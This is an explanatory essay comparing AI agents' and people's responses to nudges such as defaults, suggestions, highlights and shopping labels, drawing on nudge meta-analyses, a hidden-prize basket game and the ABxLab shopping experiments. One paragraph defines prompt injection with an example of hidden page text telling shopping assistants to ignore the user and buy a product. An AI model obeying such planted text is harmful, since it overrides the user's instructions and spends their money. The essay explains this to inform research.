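# How AI agents respond to nudges compared with people, and by what standard to judge them

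## What a nudge is and how people respond to one

A nudge is a change in how options are presented that predictably shifts what people choose, without removing any option or materially changing what the options cost or pay. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized the term in their 2008 book *Nudge*, and governments and companies soon took up the idea. Their definition also requires that a nudge be "easy and cheap to avoid". For example, a cafeteria nudges its customers when it moves the fruit to eye level but keeps the cake within reach at the same price.

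Thaler and Sunstein call the way options are presented to people "choice architecture". It includes order, defaults, labels and layout. Every menu, form and web page has a choice architecture, whether or not anyone thought much about it, because some item has to come first and something has to happen when a person does nothing.

One kind of nudge is a default, the option that takes effect unless the chooser picks another. For example, an employer may enrol new staff in the pension plan but let them leave. Another is a suggestion, which recommends an option without selecting it, as when a waiter mentions the fish. A social-proof label, such as a "best seller" badge on a kettle, shows what other people chose. Highlighting information also works as a nudge by making a fact easier to see, as when a shelf label shows the price per kilo in large type.

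### Software that chooses for people

An agent here is a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it) that takes actions on a user's behalf, such as clicking, buying or calling other software. The user states a goal, such as "find me a decent desk lamp", and the agent carries it out. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) built a test shop for such agents. The agent receives the text of the part of the web page in view, writes out some reasoning, and picks one of nine actions, such as clicking, typing, scrolling or going back. It then receives the updated page and repeats the process until it puts a product in the cart or has taken ten actions.

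Nothing in that loop filters out the choice architecture, so the agent works from a page designed for human shoppers, including its badges and pre-ticked boxes. The user's request usually doesn't say how to treat these features. Cherep and colleagues point out that a user who had to spell out which signals to weigh might as well do the shopping alone. The agent therefore has to decide how much weight to give a "best seller" badge.

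Some web pages may already be changing to suit AI agents. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, studied over six million product listings on Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers, from before and after the release of ChatGPT. They measured how much better a language model could predict an agent's decision to select or pass over a product when given the listing's text. After the release, that gain rose by 0.143 bits, over 40 percent of the largest increase possible, while a study with human readers found little or no change in the information people could use. The data are observational, and sellers may have copied listings that sold well, so this does not prove that anyone set out to steer agents.

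### Where nudging stops

Nudges lie between plain information and coercion. A nutrition table in the same small type on every packet is plain information, and a ban on sugary drinks is coercion. Frey and Ethayarajh count placing healthy dishes at eye level as a nudge, but not banning or taxing unhealthy ones.

The line between nudges and information is less clear. A "best seller" badge draws attention, but if it is true, it may also be evidence of quality. The neutral word "cue" covers any feature of the presentation that may sway a choice, whether or not it carries information about quality. Whether a sensible chooser should follow a cue depends a good deal on whether it carries such information.

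Incentives should be easier to distinguish from nudges. "Buy one, get one free" halves the price per item, so a buyer who switches to that brand has responded to a better deal. But experimenters sometimes count incentives as nudges. Cherep and colleagues include "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" and free shipping among the ten nudges in their shopping experiment, under the heading of incentives, even though they had removed multi-packs and bundles from the product list because those are economic incentives. Another of the ten messages, a warning that the product cannot be returned, also changes the terms of sale. An agent that moves toward a free second item may be doing what its user would want, so an average over all ten messages mixes ordinary price sensitivity with responses to presentation. To interpret a "nudge effect" reported in this literature, readers need to know which messages it includes.

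A dark pattern is an interface design that misleads or pressures users into choices against their own interests. One example is a countdown clock on a hotel page that restarts whenever the visitor reloads. A dark pattern can use the same mechanism as a harmless nudge. A pre-ticked box may enrol someone in a pension or sell them insurance they never wanted. The insurance box is a dark pattern because it deceives or pressures users and leaves them worse off.

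Prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads to give the agent new orders, such as invisible instructions on a product page for shopping assistants to disregard the user's request and buy that model. It has no real counterpart among human shoppers. An injection is meant to replace the user's instruction, whereas a nudge leaves the instruction in force and changes how an option looks. This distinction is firmer than Frey and Ethayarajh's, which is that an injection acts directly on the model and deprives it of options. Their claim seems too strong, since models sometimes ignore planted orders.

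### How far nudges move people

Taken literally, the definition requires a nudge to shift choices, so an attempt that fails isn't a nudge. Researchers use the word for the attempt, whether or not it works, and then measure the shift, often in percentage points. If 26 people in 100 sign up after a plain letter and 35 in 100 after a redesigned one, the effect is 9 points.

Organ donation is the famous example of a nudge with a large effect. In 2003 Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state. When the state's default was not to be a donor, 42 percent agreed to donate, compared with 82 percent when the default was to be one and 79 percent when there was no default, even though changing the answer took a mouse click. The gap was larger across European countries, where between 4 and 28 percent of people counted as consenting if they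 had to opt in, and 86 percent or more if they had to opt out.

The national figures can mislead because an opt-out register counts everyone who has never thought about donation as a willing donor. Actual donations differed much less. After adjusting for transplant infrastructure, education and religion, Johnson and Goldstein estimated 16.4 donors per million people under opt-out rules and 14.1 under opt-in. Some families object and some doctors hesitate, even when the person is registered as a donor. A later review, *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019), also treats presumed consent as one of many factors that affect how many organs reach patients.

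Johnson and Goldstein offered three explanations for why defaults influence people. People may take the default as a recommendation from whoever set it, switching takes effort, some of it unpleasant, and giving up the existing state can feel like a loss. How much each explanation contributes matters when comparing people with software. A program that can fill in forms with almost no effort has little reason to keep a default just to avoid the work of switching, though it may still treat the default as a recommendation.

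Even among defaults, the size of the effect varies widely. Frey and Ethayarajh cite automatic enrolment in American retirement plans, which raised participation among new hires from 49 to 86 percent. The effect was much smaller in an experiment on economists registering for a conference, where 39 percent paid a fee to offset the carbon from their travel when they had to opt in and 44 percent paid it when they had to opt out.

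Most nudges are not defaults, and most have smaller effects than defaults do. The best evidence comes from *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022), which compares nudge trials published in academic journals with 126 randomised trials from the records of two large American "nudge units", teams that test behavioural ideas in public services. The nudge-unit trials covered 23 million people. In the journal trials, the average nudge raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points, a third more than in the control groups. In the nudge-unit trials, it raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points, or 8 percent more than in the control groups.

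In the published analysis, selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70 percent of the gap between the journal trials and the nudge units, and differences between the nudges themselves explain most of the rest. In the working-paper version, *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020), the median treatment group had 484 people in the journal trials and 10,006 in the nudge units. A trial with only 484 people in the treatment group can reliably detect only an effect of about 6 points or more. If journals mostly print statistically significant results, the small trials they print will tend to be those in which luck pushed the estimate up. DellaVigna and Linos estimate about a one-in-ten chance that researchers would write up and publish a trial with no significant result. The nudge units kept a record of every trial, so this selection doesn't affect their average.

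Neither number is a fixed measure of how much nudges change behavior. Uri, Joe and Leif (2022), in *Meaningless Means #2*, looked up the studies behind the largest journal effects and found several that did not belong in the analysis. In one, shoppers heard that organic bananas cost no more than other brands, and the organic share of sales rose from 25 to 76 percent, but the study compared sales with the previous week's rather than with those of a randomly assigned group. In response, DellaVigna and Linos rechecked their largest effects and lowered the journal average from 8.7 to 6.4 percentage points. The 1.4 probably understates what nudging can do, because it comes mainly from letters and emails that simplify information, remind people or mention what others do. The nudge units could rarely change a default, and the analysis left out the one trial that did.

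Researchers also disagree more broadly about whether the average nudge has any effect. In 2022 Mertens, Herberz and colleagues pooled more than 440 effects from over 200 publications and found an average of d = 0.43, or 43 percent of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people differ on an outcome. Two replies appeared that July. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) corrected for results that had probably gone unpublished, which reduced the average to 0.04. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) also reported an average near zero.

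Maier and colleagues' title overstates their results. Across all the studies, their analysis was inconclusive about whether there was any average effect. The evidence was clearly against an average effect for nudges that supply information, but for those that alter the structure of a choice, a category that includes defaults, the estimate was 0.12, with a range from 0 to 0.43. In *Rejoinder*, a later reply on their blog Bayesian Spectacles, they wrote that in hindsight they would have added "overall" to the title, since some nudges might well work. A more basic objection, made on the methods blog Data Colada, is that averages over such different studies are meaningless, corrected or not.

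Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) disputes the corrections' assumption that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. If the curve is centred near zero, many nudges must backfire. Yet 91 percent of the recorded effects are positive, so the models must treat the missing failures as unpublished. The same data would also fit a lopsided distribution, in which most nudges do very little and a few do a lot, and the models cannot distinguish between the two. This is a good objection. Replication Index also reports that the truly positive effects average 0.26 even on the model Maier and colleagues used, but this is weaker support than it looks. Any wide distribution has a positive half, and a bell curve centred exactly on zero with that model's spread would give about 0.24. Stronger support comes from an analysis that does not assume a bell curve and predicts that about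 72 percent of the significant positive findings would hold up in an exact repeat.

The largest recent synthesis, *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025), drew on 269 meta-analyses and found a small mean effect of 0.173, which fell to 0.063 after correction for publication bias. The pool includes financial incentives and training in decision skills, so these figures are not for nudges alone. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, which covered only randomised field trials, found that making an option more convenient or more visible changed behaviour more than messages about social norms did.

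People's responses to nudges vary too much to provide a single standard for judging agents. A reminder letter may shift people's behaviour by one or two percentage points, while a default may shift it by five or by forty. An experiment on agents therefore needs a human baseline, which is the behaviour of people who do the same task with the same cues. Without one, researchers cannot tell whether a 20-point shift in an agent's choices is larger than the shift people show under the same nudge, which is what hypersensitivity means.

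One question is whether nudges move agents in the same direction as people, and by as much. Another is whether being swayed by a nudge is a fault at all, in a person or an agent. Experiments with a good human baseline can show whether the effects are the same size, but they cannot show that the human response was right. A shopper who follows a truthful cue to save an hour of comparing kettles may have done nothing wrong.

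## A game with hidden prizes, played by people and by agents

The claim that an agent responds to nudges as people do can mean at least four things. The agent's choices may shift in the same direction as people's, or by the same amount. It may search for information in the same way before it chooses. Or its runs may differ from one another as much as people do. Any of these can hold without the rest. For example, an agent could pick the option most people pick without comparing anything first. Or every run of a model could take a default six times in ten, while some people always take it and others never do.

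Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, tested direction, amount and search with a game that psychologists had used on people. Nudges shifted most models' choices in the same direction as people's, but by more. Some models, however, resisted one kind of suggestion more than people did. Cherep also led the work on the test shop.

### The rules

*Optimal nudging* (Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths, 2020) sets out the idea behind the game. Nobody can watch a person weigh up an option, so the experimenters hide the relevant facts in the cells of a table and charge a fee for opening each one. The clicks then show what the player looked at and when the player stopped looking. People in the 2020 experiment chose among six gambles. The agents played the version with prizes and baskets, which the same three researchers published in 2023.

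Each row of the table is a type of prize, with its value in points, and each column is a basket. A cell holds the number of prizes of that type in that basket, anywhere from 0 to 10 and 5 on average. The player can open as many cells as they like, usually for 2 points each, and then picks a basket. If p is the value of a prize and n is the number of those prizes in the chosen basket, the player earns

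net points = (p₁ × n₁) + (p₂ × n₂) + … − (fee × cells opened)

The prize values always add up to 30. Since a basket has five of each prize on average, a player who picks blindly can expect 5 × 30 = 150 points.

The preprint *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) reprints an example from the players' instructions. There are five baskets and two kinds of prize, A worth 23 points and B worth 7. The player opens three cells and finds four As in basket 2, five As in basket 4 and three Bs in basket 3. The player picks basket 4, which turns out to have four Bs as well, and earns (5 × 23) + (4 × 7) = 143 points, or 137 after 6 points in fees.

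That player was unlucky. Five As is the average, so basket 4 still looked worth 150 points, no more than the baskets the player hadn't touched. If the cell had shown eight As, the basket would have looked worth about (8 × 23) + (5 × 7) = 219 points, and the player would have had little reason to keep searching. Good play mostly means opening cells in the valuable rows first and stopping once a basket looks good enough.

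### How the agents played

Cherep and colleagues turned the table into text, with a question mark in each hidden cell. The models called one software function to open a cell, another to pick a basket and, in some rounds, a third to accept or decline an offer. The researchers tested fourteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Each model played about 300 to 340 rounds per type of nudge under each of three prompt styles. The researchers compared the models with the people in the 2023 experiments, using matching prizes, fees and baskets, and did not recruit new human players.

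An early workshop version of the study, *Superficial Alignment, Subtle Divergence, and Nudge Sensitivity in LLM Decision-Making*, covered only the default nudge. The 2025 preprint covered all the nudges but only eight older models. The 2026 paper added six more models.

The table shows how often people and models followed four of the cues, according to Cherep and colleagues in the 2026 paper.

| Cue | What counts as following it | People | Models above people | Models below people |
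|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Ending up with the offered basket | 88% | Seven models, at 94–100% | None reported |
| Early suggestion | Choosing the suggested basket | 35% | Eight models | None reported |
| Late suggestion | Choosing the suggested basket | 25% | Many models, at 42–77% | Gemini 2.5 Flash at 13%, o3 Mini at 7% |
| Discount on a prize that is not the most valuable | Opening a cell in that row first | 57% | Eight models, at 83–100% | None reported |

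The strongest reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they act, mostly did not differ significantly from people. They may still have behaved differently, but they clearly complied with nudges less than some older models, which did so almost every time.

### Defaults

In a default round, the game offers the player a basket before they open anything. The offer includes the explanation that this basket pays the most when the prizes are equally valuable, which is true because the game always offers the basket with the most prizes in total.

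How good the offer is depends on the prize values. Suppose one basket has three As and nine Bs, and another has six As and four Bs. The game would offer the first because it has twelve prizes and the second has ten. If both prizes are worth 15 points, the first basket is better, at 180 points to 150. If A is worth 23 points and B is worth 7, the second is better, at 166 points to 132. The player can see the prize values from the start, so a careful player could trust the offer more when the values are close together.

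Without the offer, people ended up with that same basket in 51 percent of rounds, and most models came close to this rate. With the offer, people took it in 88 percent of rounds, a shift of 37 percentage points. GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3 Mini shifted further in the same direction, taking it every time.

GPT-3.5 Turbo shifted the most, from 34 to 99 percent, but its starting point was unusual because it was probably picking more or less blindly. It opened hardly any cells, and blind picking would hit the default basket about 35 percent of the time if rounds with two baskets and rounds with five were equally common. With so little information, it had little basis for rejecting the basket it was offered.

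It's also hard to say how much more sensitive the other models were, because people already accepted so often that a model could exceed them by only 12 points. A model slightly more sensitive than people and one that would accept any offer could both reach 100 percent.

Calling the offer a "default" is a bit misleading too, because the player has to accept or decline it, and the instructions call the basket "recommended". So the experiment tests whether agents follow a recommendation that comes with a true reason and saves them from having to search, not whether they would leave a pre-ticked box alone.

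Cherep and colleagues describe the models' behavior as near-automatic compliance. That description fits a model that always ends up with the offered basket, but people weren't very discriminating either. In the preprint, people accepted at the start about equally often whether or not the offered basket was the best one. They accepted less often than most models, but apparently not because they had spotted the bad offers. The models that always accepted earned slightly more than people did in these rounds.

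According to the preprint, Gemini 1.5 Pro always declined the offer at the start unless it had seen examples of human play. Yet it finished with the default basket in roughly 90 percent of rounds, about as often as people. The nudge would therefore seem to have backfired if a researcher looked only at the model's first answer, but to have had about the same effect as on people if they looked only at its final choice.

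### Early and late suggestions

In the suggestion rounds, the game points to a basket and opens one of its cells for free. An early suggestion appears before the player has done anything. A late one appears after the player has provisionally picked one of five baskets, and adds a sixth basket. The game suggests baskets without regard to how good they are, so a player who always follows suggestions does no better on average than one who picks blindly.

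The free cell does carry information because, according to the preprint, it is the cell with the highest count in the basket. One example suggestion is to consider basket 6 because it has eight A prizes, where A is worth 19 points and B is worth 11. If the basket also had an average number of Bs, it would pay (8 × 19) + (5 × 11) = 207 points. The true expectation is a little lower, since the game selects the basket's highest count, but it is far above 150. Taking this suggestion is reasonable, but eight prizes would be a weaker reason to choose the basket if each were worth only one point.

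A sixth basket filled at random is the best of the six about 17 percent of the time. People followed early suggestions in 35 percent of rounds, which may be reasonable for players who want to save on fees and have just seen one of the basket's cells for free. Eight of the fourteen models followed them significantly more often. In the preprint, GPT-4o did so in 64 percent of rounds and Claude 3 Haiku in 99 percent. No sensible use of the free cell could justify 99 percent, because that cell must have been unimpressive in many rounds.

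The models differed in how often they followed late suggestions, which came at the end of a round. Many followed them in 42 to 77 percent of rounds, compared with 25 percent for people, but Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in only 13 percent and o3 Mini in only 7 percent, both significantly less often than people. Yet o3 Mini was among the models that followed early suggestions too readily, and suggestions at the start of a round swayed it more than they swayed people. Whether agents were more easily swayed than people therefore depended on both the model and the timing of the suggestion.

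Cherep and colleagues call this inverse hypersensitivity and argue that timing alone is influencing the models, since it does not change a suggestion's value. That seems only partly right, because timing does change what the player compares the suggested basket with. At first the player knows nothing about the other baskets, but by the time a late suggestion arrives, the player has already picked one, often after paying to look inside. A sensible player should therefore follow late suggestions somewhat less often, as people did.

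Even so, 7 percent looks too low. The new basket should be better than the provisional choice at least 17 percent of the time, and more often if the player's first search was poor. The comparison is rough, because a player who has seen only part of a basket can't always tell that it is better. Still, o3 Mini seems to have stuck with its first choice too often. Readers could easily mistake this failure to use information for healthy resistance to nudging.

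In the preprint, the GPT models had the opposite problem and often switched to the late suggestion even when it was worse than the basket they had already picked. The Claude and Gemini models and o3 Mini did this less.

Two weaknesses in the comparison make the exact gaps uncertain. First, the experiment had no six-basket rounds without a suggestion, so it can't show how often players would have picked the suggested basket anyway. The default rounds do have such a control. Second, the human figure for late suggestions is 25 percent in the 2026 paper but 34 percent in the preprint, although both use the same earlier experiment. This may be because the two versions fit different statistical models. If the human figure is 34 percent, a model at 42 percent is only slightly above it, but a model at 77 percent is still far above it.

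### Highlighted prizes

Rounds with the highlighting nudge have five baskets and three prizes. The game picks one prize at random and lets the player open cells in its row for 1 point each instead of the usual 3. The researchers record whether the player's first click lands in that row.

When the low-fee row belonged to the most valuable prize, people started there 94 percent of the time. When another prize was worth more, they started there only 57 percent of the time, so they considered the prize's value as well as the fee. Most models distinguished much less between the two cases. In the second case, Gemini 1.5 Pro started in the low-fee row 100 percent of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 97 percent and GPT-5 Mini 95 percent. Eight models clearly exceeded the human rate, and GPT-4o was the lowest of them at 83 percent.

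*AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026), a news report on the study, describes the cheap row in these rounds as misleading information and a "bad highlight". This makes the models' behavior sound worse than it was, because the discount is real and nobody tells the player that the row is important. The measure also covers only the first cell that a player opens, and a player who starts in the wrong row can still end up with the best basket.

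Starting in the cheap row may be sensible even when its prize is not the most valuable one. Suppose the prizes are worth 2, 18 and 10 points, as in the players' instructions. If the 10-point row is on sale, a cell there is a decent bargain. It is a bit more than half as informative as a cell in the 18-point row, since a difference of one prize changes the payoff by 10 points instead of 18, and it costs a third as much. If the 2-point row is on sale, the discount is nearly worthless, because even three extra prizes would add only 6 points. The study counts both cases as suboptimal. A model that nearly always starts in the cheap row must be making some bad purchases, but the rate of 83 to 100 percent also includes purchases that may be sensible.

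Large type on a shelf label takes a shopper less attention to read, and Callaway and colleagues represent this as a lower fee for information. That is a reasonable model of a person scanning a shelf, but an agent reads all the text it receives, so large type may not save it any effort. The highlighting rounds therefore show how models respond to a lower fee, but not whether they respond to emphasis in the same way.

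Some models usually did not start in the cheap row, even when it belonged to the most valuable prize and was clearly the right place to start. In those rounds, GPT-3.5 Turbo started there 24 percent of the time and Claude 3 Haiku 1 percent. The preprint also reports an average over both kinds of round. By that measure, people started in the cheap row 81 percent of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3 Mini did so more often, and the other five models less often. Some of those five opened few cells of any kind in these rounds, which may explain part of the difference.

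### Nudges computed to help

The remaining nudge opens six cells for free at the start of the round, without pointing to any basket. Three are always random. The other three are either random too, or the cells with the counts furthest from 5 on the board, or cells that a computer program has chosen to help a human player as much as possible. The number of free cells stays the same, so only the quality of the information changes.

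The program relies on a resource-rational model of people, which assumes that they choose as well as they can once the cost of gathering and processing information is counted. Callaway and colleagues describe the method for their earlier game. A simulated player starts with average expectations about every hidden cell. It opens a cell when the expected improvement in its choice is worth more than the fee, and otherwise it stops and takes the option that looks best. For each possible nudge, the program then calculates

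value of the nudge = expected payoff of the final choice − expected fees

and searches for the nudge with the highest value. The program knows what is in the hidden cells, so it can favor the ones that will lead the simulated player to a good option. In the 2020 game the nudge lowered the fees for some cells, whereas in the prize game it opens them outright.

People earned 163 points on average with the random cells, 170 with the extreme ones and 175 with the computed ones. Ten of the fourteen models improved in the same order. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, went from 157 to 162 to 176. GPT-4o Mini stayed between 130 and 138 whichever cells the game opened. So most of the models used better information when they had it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents simply obey any instruction on the page.

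Cherep and colleagues also tried three ways of designing nudges specifically for the models, based on how the models had played. For the stronger reasoning models, they found no clear improvement over the nudges designed for people. This is good news for anyone building pages to help both people and agents, but it may also help people with worse intentions. Callaway and colleagues note in their 2020 paper that the same method can maximize the chance that someone picks a particular option, and the mathematics doesn't require that option to be a good one.

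### How they searched

The game's record of opened cells also shows that people and models mostly reached their choices in different ways.

The researchers used a statistic called D to compare how many cells people and each model opened per round. For every number of cells, they took the share of rounds in which people opened that many or fewer, and did the same for the model. D is the largest gap between the two shares. For example, if people open five or fewer cells in 80 percent of rounds and a model does so in 10 percent, D is at least 0.7. D is 0 when the two distributions match and 1 when they do not overlap.

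Nearly every model differed significantly from people, with D mostly between 0.27 and 0.98. To show how large D can be between two groups of people, Cherep and colleagues repeatedly split the human players into random halves and computed D between them.

The models erred in different directions. GPT-3.5 Turbo usually picked a basket without opening any cells. GPT-4o Mini opened far too many, and in the preprint Cherep and colleagues found that it tended to open them in multiples of five, as if it were working through whole rows or columns. Opening all 25 cells of a five-by-five board uses up 50 points, while the best possible play earns only about 34 points more than picking blindly. A player who opens everything will always find the best basket but will usually end up with fewer points than if they had picked blindly.

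People opened cells fairly evenly across the board, but Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku opened more cells in the left columns, and on five-by-five boards Claude 3 Haiku often moved along the diagonal. Favoring the left does no harm by itself, since the baskets are in no particular order. Moving along the diagonal is worse, because opening all five cells uses 10 points and shows only one count from each basket, each for a different prize. If the prizes are worth 3, 1, 6, 16 and 4 points, the player sees the count of the 16-point prize for only one basket and has no good way to compare that basket with the others.

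Cherep told Dolan that the most surprising result was how often models differed from people more in strategy than in outcomes. A model could earn about as much as people while searching very differently. The difference in strategy matters for predicting what an agent will do elsewhere. A model that opens no cells and takes the default looks fine as long as the default is good, but those rounds are little help in predicting how it would do with a bad one.

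The game is less informative about how much individuals differ. People took the default 88 percent of the time, which could mean that each player declined now and then or that a small group declined most of the time. A model's rounds are repeated runs of the same program, and Cherep and colleagues set the randomness of its output low where they could. A model that takes the default in every round has no spread in that situation. But the yardstick for D compares two halves of a group of people, which doesn't measure how much one person differs from the next.

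### Prompts and examples

Cherep and colleagues tried two simple ways to make the models behave more like people. One was to ask the model to reason step by step before acting, and the other was to show it twelve rounds played by people, half with a nudge and half without. For defaults, according to the preprint, the person accepted the default in three of the six nudged rounds and declined it in the other three.

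Asking the models to reason step by step made them open fewer cells overall, but most otherwise played much as before. In the preprint's suggestion rounds, it brought the number of cells o3 Mini opened close to the human pattern, with a D of 0.18. In the highlighting rounds, it reduced the gap for GPT-4o Mini from 0.89 to 0.73, which is still very large.

The human examples did more, bringing D down to between 0.16 and 0.34 for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o3 Mini in the preprint's default rounds. In the suggestion rounds, GPT-4o reached 0.12, and its search no longer differed significantly from people's. Other models' searches remained far from people's, and results in the highlighting rounds were mixed. The preprint has no results with human examples for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which could not fit them into its input, or for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not tested this way for lack of resources.

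The examples were not a fair sample of human play. The researchers used only rounds in which the person had opened at least one cell, so a model that copied them would learn to look before choosing. The default examples also showed people declining the default half the time, though people ended up with the default basket in 88 percent of nudged rounds. If anything, this should have pushed the models toward declining more often than people do. Yet neither the examples nor the step-by-step prompt got rid of the excessive response to nudges, so a model can apparently learn to search more like a person and still give too much weight to a suggestion.

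### Small stakes and no user

People played this game for very little money. Thirty points were worth one cent, so a typical round paid five or six cents and opening fifteen cells cost a penny. Over the 32 rounds of the default experiment, the average player would have earned a bonus of about $1.80. At those rates, players may well have cared more about their time than about the fees for opening cells, and some may have accepted the default because they wanted to finish. Larger prizes might have made them search more and accept the default less often, so the human baseline could change with the stakes.

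The models received the same promise of real money as the human players, but the models' points were worth no money. They also received the same information in a text table, while people clicked on a graphical one. Cherep told Dolan that the effect might look different outside such a controlled setting.

A bigger difference from ordinary use is that the agent isn't acting on anyone's behalf. Players are told exactly what every prize is worth, so researchers can work out the best choice and compare it with the player's. Someone who asks an agent for "a decent desk lamp" hasn't said how much brightness matters compared with color. The agent has to guess, and a recommendation or a "best seller" badge could help it do so.

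## Shopping experiments with prices, ratings and labels

Agents often have to make this kind of guess in online shops. Cherep and colleagues studied how they make it in the test shop described earlier, ABxLab, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They concluded that agents respond far more strongly than people to prices, customer ratings and short persuasive labels. Their figures support this better for ratings and prices than for labels. Of the seventeen models, sixteen responded more strongly than people to ratings, fourteen to prices and eight to labels.

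### How the shop works

ABxLab's software fetches each web page, edits its code and passes the result to the agent, so a new label or price looks like part of the original shop. In each trial, the agent has two product pages open in separate tabs and is instructed to visit both, take notes and add the best product to the cart. It is given no budget and no information about what the user cares about.

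Both products come from the same category. In the main experiment, their ratings differ by at most 10 points on a 100-point scale, and the more expensive one costs at most 50 percent more. The researchers dropped products whose titles already contained phrases such as "top-rated".

Each of the ten labels is a line of text under the product's title. Two present the product as recommended by leading experts or as the top pick of Wirecutter, a product-review site. Two indicate popularity with other buyers (best-seller status, or more than 50,000 purchases), two suggest scarcity (a limited edition, or an offer that ends within the hour), and two offer free shipping or a free second item. The remaining two are warnings that a newer version exists or that the buyer can't return the product. Cherep and colleagues count a warning on one product as a nudge toward the other.

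Each version of the experiment had 1,500 trials, which combined ten labels, fifty pairs of products and three arrangements (no label, a label on the first product, or a label on the second). Seventeen models completed all three versions, for 76,500 trials, and smaller tests brought the total to over 80,000. The researchers also recruited 30 people online, who made 50 choices each and together covered the 1,500 trials of the main version.

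### What moved people and agents

The effects in this experiment are differences between how often shoppers picked each of the two products shown together. If the products are otherwise equal, a label effect of 10 points means that shoppers picked the labelled one about 55 percent of the time and its rival about 45 percent, so the effect is about twice the shift from an even split. An effect of 100 points would mean that they always picked the labelled one.

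The table shows the effects, in points, that Cherep and colleagues estimated for people and six of the models. An asterisk marks an effect that is not statistically significant.

| | Higher rating | Lower price | Label | Viewed first | Label, when rating and price are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.0* | 9.4* | 9.9 | 4.0* | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 | −9.2* | 55.9 |
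| GPT-4o | 33.8 | 31.9 | 30.7 | −10.0* | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 16.7 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 7.7 | 13.4* | 48.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 1.4* | 5.2* | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 2.9* | −0.9* | 0.5* | 88.8 | 0.0* |

Only labels significantly affected people, and most of that effect seems to come from the Wirecutter label. That label also had the largest average effect on the models, followed by the free second item and the "best seller" line. Wirecutter tests products, so its pick would be better evidence of quality than most of the other labels, if the label were true. ABxLab put each label on each of the two products in turn, so the Wirecutter label was true only by accident, but neither people nor agents could know that.

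Individual models varied widely around the average. Claude Sonnet 4's label effect was nearly four times as large as people's, GPT-5's was only a little larger than people's, and Llama 4 Maverick's was close to zero.

A small label effect doesn't always mean that a model shops well. GPT-4.1 Nano ignored the labels, but it also ignored prices and ratings and nearly always bought whichever product it viewed first. It would still pass a test that measured only how much nudges affected its choices.

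Most of the other models relied mainly on ratings. Among these, o4 Mini had the largest rating effect, at 81 points. Cherep and colleagues point out that customer ratings often correlate poorly with objective measures of quality. A rating gap of a few points is also weak evidence if few customers left a rating, and one headphone page in the experiment showed a score of 70 percent from two reviews.

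The researchers also varied the price gap in a separate set of pairs. Agents tended to choose the cheaper product, but once it was clearly cheaper, a bigger saving made them only a little more likely to choose it. A shopper choosing between two different cameras should care more about saving $40 than about saving $2. So an agent can sensibly prefer low prices and still give too little weight to the size of the saving.

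As a check, the researchers gave six of the models three products at a time. The highest rating had an even larger effect, between 74 and 98 points, while the label effects ranged from 5 to 25 points. This test was smaller, with 20 sets of products, but it suggests that the main pattern isn't limited to choices between two products.

### When price and rating are equal

Cherep and colleagues then removed the differences that the agents usually based their choices on. In the second version of the experiment, the two products in each pair had the same rating. In the third, ABxLab also showed the same price for both.

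The label's effect on GPT-5's choices rose from 13.4 points in the main version to 21.7 when ratings were equal, and to 53.3 when both ratings and prices were equal. In that last case, GPT-5 picked the labelled product roughly 77 percent of the time. The effect of price also grew once ratings were equal, rising from 30 to 93 points for Llama 4 Maverick.

The researchers infer that agents choose by rating first, then by price if the ratings are the same, and then by label if the prices are the same too. After ABxLab equalised the prices, products that used to be cheaper no longer had an advantage, so the agents had been responding to the price on the page and not to some other feature that cheap products tend to share.

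The 53 points may not show a bias. A shopper choosing between two kettles with the same price and rating has to pick one somehow. A "best seller" badge is a weak reason to prefer one kettle, but there may be no reason to prefer the other. In that case, always following the badge would be a good policy, and a label effect of 100 points would be no worse than one of 10.

The effect of product order suggests that the agents were breaking ties when they had little else to go on. In the third version, many models developed a strong preference for the product they viewed second, although the order of two tabs has no bearing on quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro's order effect, for example, rose from almost zero in the main version to 47 points when rating and price were equal.

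Still, tie-breaking doesn't justify every choice that follows a label. The products in these trials were different and had different descriptions, although Cherep and colleagues call them otherwise identical on their project page. An agent that follows the badge may overlook a difference that should have decided the choice, such as longer battery life. Claude Sonnet 4 also had a label effect of 37 points in the main version, where price and rating usually gave it a better basis for choosing.

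A more direct test is to raise the labelled product's price and see when the agent stops choosing it. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, did this with headphones and coffee makers. The two products in each pair had the same rating, number of ratings and specifications, but one carried an extra sentence. The researchers raised that product's price in steps, up to 26 percent above the other's, and measured the sentence's value to the model as the premium at which the model chose the product only half the time.

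Most of the tests used GPT-4o. At equal prices, it chose headphones described with a plain factual sentence in nearly 100 percent of trials, and likewise headphones described as a best-selling model with over 10,000 customers. But it stopped choosing the headphones with the plain sentence when they cost about 2 percent more, and those with the sales claim when they cost about 13 percent more, or $17 on a $130 pair. Like the plain sentence, "Only a few left in stock" did little more than break ties, since it won 95 percent of the time at equal prices but offset a price difference of just 1.6 percent.

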